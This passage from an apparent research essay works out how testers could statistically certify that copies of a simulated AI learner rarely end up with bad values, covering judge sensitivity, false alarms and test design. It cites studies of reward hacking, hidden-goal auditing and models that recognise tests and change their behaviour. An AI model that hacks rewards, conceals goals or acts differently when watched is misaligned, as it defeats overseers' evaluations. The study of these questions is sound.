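where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that two separately trained copies assign to each action, and D measures how far apart these probabilities are. Their method makes a copy act more randomly wherever it is unsure how good its options are. Each copy has two internal estimates of an action's value, and the method uses the disagreement between them as a stand-in for the disagreement between separate copies. On 18 simulated control tasks, the method cut the divergence between copies by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance of their scores, without lowering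 performance. A certifier might like such a design because each run would be more informative about the others, but copies can also be consistently bad.

The most useful repeated runs for studying bad behaviour concern reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs with 33 recipes on programming problems with known loopholes. They recorded the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts cheated. Onset varied even between runs with the same recipe. For eight recipes with ten runs each, they used five runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and were off by 24% on average.

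The order of the training problems also had a large effect on when hacking began. With orders that the researchers chose to delay hacking, it began 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders. How often a model cheated before training was a poor predictor of this timing, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to become dominated by cheating. Copies in a simbox might likewise differ in when they turn bad as well as whether they do, which is another reason for a certificate to state its time horizon.

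Trying to suppress hacking doesn't make copies uniform either. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalised hacking during training and found that the same recipe could produce one copy that solved problems honestly and another that submitted almost nothing.

Emergent misalignment is even closer to a bad value outcome. A model that learns from a narrow set of harmful examples, such as reckless financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. There is little evidence on how much this varies from seed to seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 datasets but trains only one copy for each of the 104 combinations, so its error bars leave out the variation between copies. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also relies mostly on single models, because retraining costs far more than testing the same model again.

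Training only one copy is risky. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three copies with each of two reward rules and measured how strongly each copy's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. With one rule, the three measurements were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so training only the second copy would have given the wrong sign.

There is some evidence that the data a copy is trained on matters more than the course its training takes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one harmful dataset. They found no strong cases in which a copy learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved in general.

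A recipe can have an effect because of an incidental feature of its data, though. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model and make it resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Testers of upbringings could make the same mistake if, for example, all the kind caregivers also talked more. The distribution of upbringings should vary such features independently.

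### Animals with the same genes

Amazon mollies are small fish that reproduce by cloning. In 2017 David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf reported that mollies separated at birth and raised alone in nearly identical tanks still developed lasting individual differences in behaviour. Mollies that spent part of their early lives with companions varied about as much. The biologists suggested that individuality may be an inevitable and perhaps unpredictable result of development.

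In a 2013 study, Julia Freund and colleagues put 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure with plenty to explore and tracked their movements. The mice became less alike with age, and those that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Small early differences probably reinforced themselves, as they might among copies of one learner.

A certifier should therefore expect copies to differ even after the same upbringing. A side study could measure how much they differ, for example by raising ten copies in each of 30 upbringings and comparing the variation within each group of ten with the variation between groups. If most of the variation is within groups, then most of it is due to chance, and a developer can't remove that part by choosing better caregivers. The animal experiments measured activity and exploration, so they don't show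 how much copies would differ in bad values.

### Twins and adopted children

Human studies do measure something like values. Their standard tool, the ACE model, divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share due to genes, C the share due to the home that siblings have in common, and E everything else. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so the correlations r between twins are

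r(identical) = A + C
r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, then A is 0.5, C is 0 and E is 0.5. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes says this is about what researchers usually find for adults in rich countries. E includes measurement error as well as luck and biological noise, according to Slate Star Codex's *Non-Shared Environment Doesn't Just Mean Schools And Peers* (2016).

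In 2002, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour and attributed 41% of the differences between people to genes, 16% to the shared home and 43% to everything else. The genetic share may be larger for callousness. In a 2005 study of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the gap between extremely callous children and the rest to genes.

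Byrnes concludes that ordinary differences in parenting have small effects on what a child is like as an adult. He explains this by treating children as active learners. By adulthood, a person has had some 200,000 hours in which to try being dishonest, antisocial or vain, and has kept doing whatever felt good on balance, which depends on innate drives. Upbringing matters more for things a person might never think to try, such as an obscure hobby. If Byrnes is right, nearly every copy of a learner will try lying at some point, and its innate drives will determine whether it keeps lying.

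Byrnes makes several exceptions. Home and local culture strongly influence which religion or political party people belong to, and a copy's loyalty to its makers might work more like party membership than like honesty. He also limits the rule to the range of common middle-class homes. Severe malnutrition has lifelong effects, and he thinks extreme abuse and neglect probably do too. Twin and adoption studies can't detect the effect of anything that happens to every child or to almost none. For example, all the children studied had bodies and human company, and an artificial learner may have neither.

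One objection is that parents can matter without making siblings alike. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* explains that C covers only influences that make children in the same family more similar. If a father's temper makes one daughter timid and the other defiant, his influence counts toward E. Byrnes replies that when researchers measured differences in how parents treat siblings, they found no effect distinguishable from zero.

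In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev raises a different objection, that twin studies count interactions between genes and the shared home as purely genetic. Suppose a strict home makes bold children cruel and timid children kind. Strictness then has no effect on average across all children, but it has a large effect if a developer copies only the bold temperament. Byrnes cites a 2020 adoption study of education that found no such interaction, which is somewhat reassuring, although years of schooling are a very different outcome from cruelty.

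Byrnes warns that an influence can explain very little of the variation between people and still be worth acting on. This is especially true for a certifier, who needs to detect changes in the rate of rare failures. If harsh parenting doubled the rate of some terrible outcome from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, a twin study would almost certainly miss it.

Children from Romania's orphanages show the effects of an upbringing outside the ordinary range. In 2017, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues compared 165 of these children, adopted by British families, with 52 children adopted within Britain. The Romanian adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British ones. Those who had stayed longer were more likely to have autism-like traits, trouble paying attention and an unusual lack of reserve with strangers, and these problems lasted into adulthood. Even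 so, about a fifth of the long-stay group had no such problems at any assessment. The study supports including severe neglect in the upbringing distribution, but it doesn't show how many copies neglect would turn bad, because none of these problems is the same as callousness.

### Why the human rate of psychopathy is a poor guide

The rate of psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and disregard for others, seems a natural benchmark, but it depends heavily on how psychopathy is defined. In 2021, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled surveys of the general adult population and estimated that 4.5% of people qualify. Using only the studies that relied on the most established clinical checklist, they estimated 1.2%. The rate in a certificate would likewise depend heavily on its definition of bad.

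Copies of one learner with human-like drives would not necessarily become psychopaths at the human rate of about one in a hundred. People differ genetically in their drives, so the human rate is an average over millions of slightly different drive sets. A developer would release only one set, which every copy would share.

For a rough calculation, suppose that callousness follows a bell curve, that genes account for half the variance, and that the most callous 1% of people count as bad. If many clones of one person grew up in ordinary homes, the standard deviation of their callousness would be about 71% of the general population's (√0.5 ≈ 0.71), and their average would depend on that person's genes.

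| Genetic tendency of the person cloned | Share of clones that turn out bad |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation less callous than average | 1 in 110,000 |
| Average | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 standard deviation more callous | 1 in 90 |
| 2 standard deviations more callous | 1 in 10 |

All four people come from a population in which 1 person in 100 is bad. The standard deviations measure only the genetic part, so the first three rows describe unremarkable people. The exact figures are unreliable because real callousness may not follow a bell curve and E includes measurement error. But the rate for one drive set could plausibly be a hundred times lower than the human average or ten times higher. Byrnes expects engineers to copy the human drives imperfectly, which would raise the rate further.

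### Failures too rare for these experiments

Most of these experiments are also far too small to reveal a fault that affects one copy in 1,000. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 4% with the 40 mice, 5% with the 50 language models and 10% with the 100 BERTs. The 1,000 fine-tunings of each BERT would have given a 63% chance, but the researchers were counting wrong answers about paraphrases.

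The frequency of rare cases also can't be safely inferred from the common ones. The ACE model describes how much people vary overall, and two designs with the same overall variation can produce very different numbers of extreme copies. Human surveys are large enough to detect cases as rare as one person in 1,000, but everyone in them has human drives, a human body and a human-sized brain. A learner that nobody has built might differ in all three, so its failure rate can only be measured in runs of that learner.

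## Judging whether a run ended with bad values

Before testers can count failures, someone has to judge whether each learner ended its run with bad values. That depends on the learner's goals, which nobody can observe directly. Judges can only infer them from what the learner did during its 20 simulated years, how it acts in situations they set up, and whatever they can read from its internal states.

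Two numbers describe how accurate the verdicts are. The sensitivity, s, is the probability that the judges flag a run that ended badly. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that they flag a run that ended well.

### Four ways to judge a learner

A staged choice sets something the learner wants against someone else's interests. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* recommends situations in which the learner's act affects others so much that they would have strong opinions about it. For example, the learner might profit from lying to a guild master who can't check its work. The result is easy to record, but one choice catches only some of the learners with bad values. If such a learner lies in a fifth of these situations, a single choice catches it 20% of the time and ten independent choices catch it 89% of the time. In practice the choices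 won't be independent, because a learner may lie only when a fortune is at stake, and it would then pass any number of tests with small stakes.

Cannell also suggests letting the other agents judge. When a world ends, testers would copy the other inhabitants out of it, including the dead, and ask them which of several finished worlds they want to be resurrected into. Their answers would show how well the winner of each world had treated everyone else. But the inhabitants might prefer a charming ruler, and they may not know whether the winner lied to its overseers.

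His main instrument is a panel of randomly chosen human observers. People are already good at guessing each other's motives, and a panel may notice something no one thought to stage. The learners never see their scores, so they can't learn to please the panel. But judging takes a long time. If three judges spend eight hours each on every run, the reference test needs 72,000 hours of judging, or about 36 years of full-time work, and each judge still sees less than 0.005% of a 20-year life.

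So Cannell would train narrow AI helpers to predict the panel's ratings. An AI judge could read the whole record of a life, but it can miss a great deal. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a company's AI system that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The AI judge had often noticed such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts, but its scoring form had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check also did not use the scores. A form for judging upbringings therefore needs a category for every kind of unacceptable value, and each category has to affect the verdict.

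The ordering system's judge was worst at finding problems that showed only across several turns of a conversation. That is a bad sign for judging values, since disloyalty may show only when someone compares a promise in year 4 with an act in year 17.

Inspecting a learner's internal states can reveal motives that don't show in its behaviour. Cannell wants judges to be able to search and compare the learners' thoughts, past and present. Researchers can already do a little of this with language models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which a model's behaviour looked harmless while readouts of its internal activity indicated concealment. But brain-like learners may be harder to read, because each copy builds its own concepts from scratch. A readout that detects the concept of deceit in one copy might detect something else in the next, so testers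 may have to recalibrate it for every run.

### When to judge and where to draw the line

Cannell's proposed agents are supposed to be selfish at first. A drive to gain power over their surroundings gets them through early learning, and concern for others takes over by the end of development. Judges who tested these agents at age six might fail nearly all of them. But Cannell admits the shift from selfishness to concern for others is hard to balance, so some agents may never make it. A selfish 20-year-old agent could be one of these, or it could just be developing late.

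The judges therefore have to reach a verdict at the age when real copies would start work. If the developer plans to put copies to work at 15, a copy that is still selfish at that age counts as bad, even if it might have improved by 25.

The certificate also has to cover later changes, so testers must judge the same copy more than once. They can run each check on a saved duplicate so that the check doesn't become part of the upbringing. Repeated checks catch more bad copies but also produce more false alarms. If one check wrongly flags 1% of good copies, ten independent checks flag 9.6% of them.

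Some cases will be hard to classify at any age. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, some of which illustrate the problem. One kind of model becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, which is odd but harmless. Another secretly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, which most developers would call unacceptable. A third cares strongly about animals and withholds information from users who might harm them. Many people would admire its concern, but it might well count as a failure under a certificate about deceiving overseers.

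Cannell calls perfect alignment "a fool's errand" and aims for the standard of the most altruistic humans. A certificate can set a lower standard because it only has to exclude unacceptable values, but it needs a rule that two strangers would apply in the same way. For example, a copy could count as bad if it lies to its overseer for its own gain in at least 2 of 20 staged choices. A threshold of one lie would catch more bad copies, but also more good ones that had misunderstood a question. When judges can't agree about a copy, it is safer to count it as bad, since that can only raise the upper bound.

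### What missed failures do to the bound

The judges flag some bad runs correctly and some good runs by mistake. If a is the share of all runs that they flag, then on average

a = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the failure rate gives

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

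In the reference test the judges flag no one, so a is zero. If there are no false alarms, the formula then gives p = 0 whether the judges catch every bad copy or only 1 in 100. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem with the ordering system, whose quality check had also flagged nothing. The number to correct is the upper bound on a, which for 3,000 runs without a flag is about 0.1%. Dividing it by the sensitivity gives the upper bound on p:

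| Sensitivity of the verdict | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0% | none |

At 50% sensitivity, the reference test supports a bound only half as strong as it seems. A developer could make up for this tolerable loss by doubling the number of runs. At 1% sensitivity, the developer would need 100 times as many runs.

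The average sensitivity can also hide a kind of failure that the judges almost never catch. Suppose they flag 90% of copies that are openly cruel but only 1% of copies that are kind in the village and disloyal to their overseers. With no flags in 3,000 runs, at most 0.11% of copies are openly cruel, but up to 10% could be disloyal. If the judges never catch disloyalty, the test gives no bound on it, however many runs there are. A certificate therefore needs a separate sensitivity for each kind of failure it is meant to exclude.

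### When false alarms swamp the count

Suppose that 1 copy in 1,000 is bad, the judges catch 90% of bad copies, and they wrongly flag 1% of good ones. In 3,000 runs they will flag about 33 copies, of which about 3 are bad and 30 are good. The observed rate is then 1.1%, 11 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern in counts of rule-breaking posts online. When violations are rare, a small false-alarm rate distorts the count far more than missed violations do.

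In principle the formula removes the false alarms, but it needs a very accurate value of f. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of runs in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad learners that the testers used to measure the judges. With 3,000 runs, 1,000 good learners and 100 bad ones, the corrected estimate in this example is 0.1% plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about f, and almost none from uncertainty about s. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judges flag bad learners hardly more often than good ones, because s is then barely larger than f and the denominator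 is close to zero.

Current AI judges often have a false-alarm rate above 1%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. It recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 non-matching pairs, a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%. A judge of upbringings with the same false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 96 good copies in the reference test.

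Measuring f is also difficult because nobody knows how to build a learner that is certain to be good. It is more practical to have a human panel re-examine every flagged copy. Even at 100 hours each, 33 copies would take less than two years of full-time work. The panel can't catch bad copies that the AI judge missed, though, and it will mistakenly clear some of the bad copies it examines. If the AI judge catches 90% of bad copies and the panel confirms 90% of those, the overall sensitivity is 81%.

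False alarms err on the safe side. If the developer counts all 33 flagged copies as bad, the upper bound on a is about 1.5%, which may be too high to be worth certifying but isn't misleading. Missed failures are more dangerous because they make the bound too low.

### Measuring sensitivity with deliberately bad learners

To measure sensitivity, testers need learners that they know are bad. They could remove the drives behind sympathy, or add a drive that rewards successful lies, and raise the altered copies in the same worlds as the ordinary ones. If they mixed 100 altered copies in with the ordinary ones without telling the judges which were which, the share of the 100 that the judges flagged would be an estimate of s.

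If the judges flagged 50 of the 100, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 40%, so a cautious developer would state a bound of 0.25% instead of 0.2%. If they flagged all 100, the sensitivity would be at least 97% with 95% confidence. The test set can contain a far larger share of bad copies than the real runs do, since s and f are separate quantities. But the correction assumes the judges do equally well on planted and natural failures.

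That assumption is doubtful. A copy without sympathy has probably been callous since infancy and may have left hundreds of clues, whereas a natural failure would have the full set of drives and might have changed only at 17, after a betrayal. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own models, which acquired their hidden behaviours through narrow extra training. Such training tends to change a small and recognisable part of a network. Bad behaviour that arises naturally may be spread more widely across the network and be harder to find.

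Planted learners can also lead testers to underestimate sensitivity. A copy without a sympathy drive might still turn out decent if it had a good upbringing, and the judges would then be right not to flag it. The testers need independent proof that each planted copy is bad, such as a simulation record of it lying for profit.

Bad copies from earlier versions of the algorithm would be more natural examples, but testers have only the ones that some judge caught, and these are likely to be easier to catch than the ones judges missed. It would be better to plant several kinds of bad learner and use the lowest sensitivity across them in the certificate.

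### How well auditors find hidden goals today

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues held such a game in 2025 with a language model whose hidden goal was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the goal. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

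AuditBench uses an AI investigator in place of human teams, so researchers can repeat the game many times. It has 56 models, each with one hidden behaviour that it has learned not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines a model, makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right. When it could only chat with the models, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which uses a second AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

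The investigator's success rate varied greatly with how a model had acquired its behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time, on average across the tools, with the easiest group, which had learned from documents. The average was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. In that group no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

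The best tools for inspecting internal states helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. When the investigator had to find a bias against AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features, and in 15 of 16 with either of two conversational tools. Another tool, which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, led models to falsely report faults, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

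If these success rates were sensitivities, the bound from the reference test would be between about 0.17% (at 58.0%) and 0.45% (at 22.2%). But the investigator knew that every model had a hidden behavior, whereas judges of upbringings would have to decide whether bad values were present at all. AuditBench includes no models without hidden behaviors, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, and judges working from a certificate would know which kinds of bad values to look for.

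### Learners that recognise a test

Sensitivity also depends on whether the learner knows it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine language models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how well each model could tell them apart by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

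Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer tests and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. In each company's line of models, the newest did best. These scores measure what models can recognise when asked directly, which is probably more than they notice on their own.

Internal readouts can show what models detect without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that in every model it examined, internal activity differs between tests and real use, even though the models rarely mention the difference. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes the model's awareness of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized".

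Anthropic has since estimated how often this happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the results in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, internal readouts suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this influence a real choice. The figure was 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card doesn't report whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

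Models can differ in how much their behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports an experiment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results tentative. If a copy with bad values reacted to a staged choice as Fable 5.2 did, one such choice would expose it only a fifth as often once it recognised the test.

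OpenAI found the opposite pattern. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A model's belief about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference.

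A learner that recognises a test might hide a bad value, which lowers s, or it might fail because it misunderstood the exercise, which raises f. Testers can't correct for either without knowing what the learner would have done in real life. More realistic tests help only for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that each new generation of models is better at spotting artificial details.

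### Learners without the idea of a simulation

Cannell's answer to this problem is to simulate worlds without computers, because a copy that has no concept of a simulation can't suspect that it is in one. But it may still suspect a trick. For example, a village apprentice knows that masters sometimes leave a coin on the table to see who takes it. Testers can make staged choices less suspicious by having them arise from ordinary events, such as a merchant overpaying by mistake.

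The drawback is that judges examine a learner quite unlike the one a developer wants to sell. An AI engineer has to understand computers, but Cannell expects agents to be harder to keep ignorant of simulations in worlds with more advanced technology. The two learners may also perceive differently, because an agent's senses adapt to the world it grows up in. He says an agent raised in a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality and would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would to accept one with four dimensions of space.

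Testers could measure part of this drawback by introducing some copies to the missing idea of a simulation. For example, they could raise 200 deliberately bad learners and let half of them read a philosopher who argues that the world is a stage built by unseen observers. If the judges caught 80 of the 100 that hadn't read him but only 40 of the 100 that had, the bound would be twice as high for copies that know about simulations, which will eventually include every copy that goes on to work in the real world.

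## What a given number of good runs proves

A record of 3,000 good runs doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because a design that goes wrong once in 10,000 lives would produce the same record about three times in four. But the record does make high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation shows how high.

### Three divided by the number of runs

If each run ends badly with probability p, it ends well with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all end well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

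(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the reference test, it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

95% confidence means that a design with a failure rate above 0.1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a bad one. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this design's rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on how plausible such a low rate was before the test. For the same 3,000 runs, the bound rises to 4.6/n, or about 0.15%, at 99% confidence and falls to 0.7/n, or about 0.023%, at 50% confidence. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, note that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for vehicle components.

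A bad run weakens the bound but doesn't abolish it. The exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, finds the value of p at which so few bad runs would happen only 5% of the time. For one bad run, the equation is

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and the solution is about 4.7/n. For two bad runs it is about 6.3/n. In a test of 3,000 runs, these bounds are 0.16% and 0.21%. The table shows how many runs a developer needs for each bound, with the computing cost at the earlier estimate of $7 million per life.

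| Upper bound | Runs needed, none bad | Runs needed, one bad | Runs needed, two bad | Cost if none is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 | $2.1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | $21 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | $210 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | $2.1 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | $21 trillion |

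To be likely to pass the reference test, a design has to be much safer than passing would prove. A design that fails 1 time in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing the test without a bad run. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

### What the bound takes for granted

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities together. If many copies share the same simulated culture, for example, they may turn bad together, and 3,000 runs then provide less evidence than 3,000 independent runs would. The formula also assumes that the judges recognise every bad copy. As the previous section showed, the bound doubles if the judges catch only half.

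The testers must draw every upbringing afresh from the stated distribution, but the upbringings don't have to be equally risky. Even if an isolated copy is 2,000 times as likely to turn bad as an ordinary one, every run has the same chance p of ending badly before the testers draw its upbringing. The bound also holds if the testers fix the share of isolated copies at exactly 1%. Doing so makes a perfect record slightly less likely for a bad design, so the bound is conservative.

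However, the bound applies only to the average. The reference test includes about 30 isolated copies, and 30 good runs show only that isolated copies turn bad less than about 10% of the time. To lower that bound to 0.1%, a developer has to raise 3,000 isolated copies.

The testers also have to account for every run. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 simulations crash before the judges reach a verdict. If the crashes had nothing to do with the copies' values, the testers can leave them out with little harm. But the worlds may have crashed because some copies started wars that overloaded the software. If the testers can't rule that out, it is safest to count all 30 as bad, which raises the bound to about 1.4%.

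Finally, the testers must commit to the algorithm, the drives, the definition of bad and the number of runs before the first run. Developers will find this the hardest condition to respect, because when a design fails they will want to repair it and try again.

### How redesign spoils the claim

Suppose a developer tries 20 designs, each with a failure rate just above 0.1%. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of passing the reference test. The chance that at least one passes is

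1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer can then publish a certificate for the lucky design as though it were the only one tested. This can happen without cheating, because a conscientious team that studies each failure, changes the drives and tests again follows the same procedure.

Such a team hopes that each repair makes the design safer, and often it will. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because testers tend to find common faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them removes less risk. As one command-and-control system improved, the testing needed to reach a given average time between failures grew from 22 to 70 times that average. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

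A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. If a developer strengthens the drive for company because lonely copies turned cruel, the new copies might lie to keep their friends. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The 2,999 good runs of the old design can't simply count toward the new one.

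A pass is even weaker evidence if the new design is tested in the old worlds. If the bad copies all grew up in villages that had a plague, the developer might tune the drives until copies cope with those particular plagues. The design would then pass in those worlds but might still fail in others. Keeping a set of held-out worlds that no designer sees prevents this. An outside body could draw the 3,000 upbringings only after the developer has submitted the final code. Once the designers have studied the failures, those worlds are still useful for development but no longer for certification.

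### Allowing for repeated attempts

Fresh worlds don't fix the problem of the 20 designs, because the 64% already assumes new worlds for each. The testers also need a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of attempts, so each of 20 designs may have only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.0025, so p ≈ 6/n

The reference test then supports a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, or the developer can keep the 0.1% by running 6,000 lives. This correction works even if the designs closely resemble each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The bound also grows slowly with the number of designs, and is only 9.9/n even with 1,000 of them. But the developer has to disclose how many designs it tried.

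Developers rarely know in advance how many attempts they will need. They could allow a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass on the first attempt and 1.25% on the second, halving it on each later attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a bound of 0.1%, the first attempt needs about 3,700 good runs, and each further attempt needs about 700 more than the one before.

Watching the results as they arrive can cause the same trouble with a single design if the testers continue until the numbers look good. Suppose they will pass a design that has no bad runs in 3,000, at most one in 4,700, or at most two in 6,300. Each rule alone would pass a design with a failure rate of 0.1% about 5% of the time, but together they pass it about 9% of the time. If the testers can keep extending the test forever, the design is certain to pass eventually. It is also certain to pass if they can restart the count after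 each bad run, and it needs about 19,000 runs on average to produce 3,000 good ones in a row. Rejecting a design at its first bad run is harmless, and it quickly rejects poor designs. A design that fails 1 time in 100 would be rejected after 100 runs on average.

Statisticians have bounds that remain valid however often someone looks. Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind during the Second World War. For example, the testers could keep a score that starts at 1 and changes after every run:

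good run: multiply the score by 0.9998/0.9990
bad run: divide the score by 5

These numbers come from comparing a failure rate of 0.02% with one of 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the testers can stop as soon as it does and claim that the rate is below 0.1%. They need about 3,740 runs if none is bad, and about 2,000 more for each bad run. Being able to check the score at any time requires about 740 more runs than fixing the number in advance, at an extra cost of about $5 billion.

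### How long the good record should last

A buyer probably cares less about an upper bound than about whether the next copies will turn out well. Bayesian statistics can answer that, but it needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, then after n good runs

P(the next m runs are all good) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

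After the reference test, the next copy has a 3,001 in 3,002 chance of turning out well. The chance that every new copy turns out well is 91% for 300 copies, 50% for 3,000, and about 3% for 100,000.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for software that runs continuously. If a program has worked for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no useful prior belief, the chance of another t hours without a failure is

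t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. A long failure-free record therefore supports about even odds of an equally long one to come. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, someone would first have to watch the program work for a billion hours.

An obvious objection is that no competent developer would start from a flat prior, which treats a failure rate of 90% as just as plausible as one of 0.01%. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own version is rather unrealistic. They therefore worked out what an observer would have to believe before a failure-free test of only a thousand hours to expect, after it, even odds of a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer gave the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and the test raised this to 50%.

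The ratio is the same for 3,000 simulated lives and three million real ones. A developer who finishes the reference test expecting three million copies to turn out well must have been nearly as confident before it. These runs can't justify that confidence, though other evidence may.

The chance of at least one bad draw depends on how many upbringings the developer draws, which can be far smaller than the number of copies it sells. A company that raises one copy and clones it a million times draws once. After the reference test, its chance of a bad draw is about 1 in 3,000 under the flat prior, but if the draw is bad, all million clones start with the same bad values.

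### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

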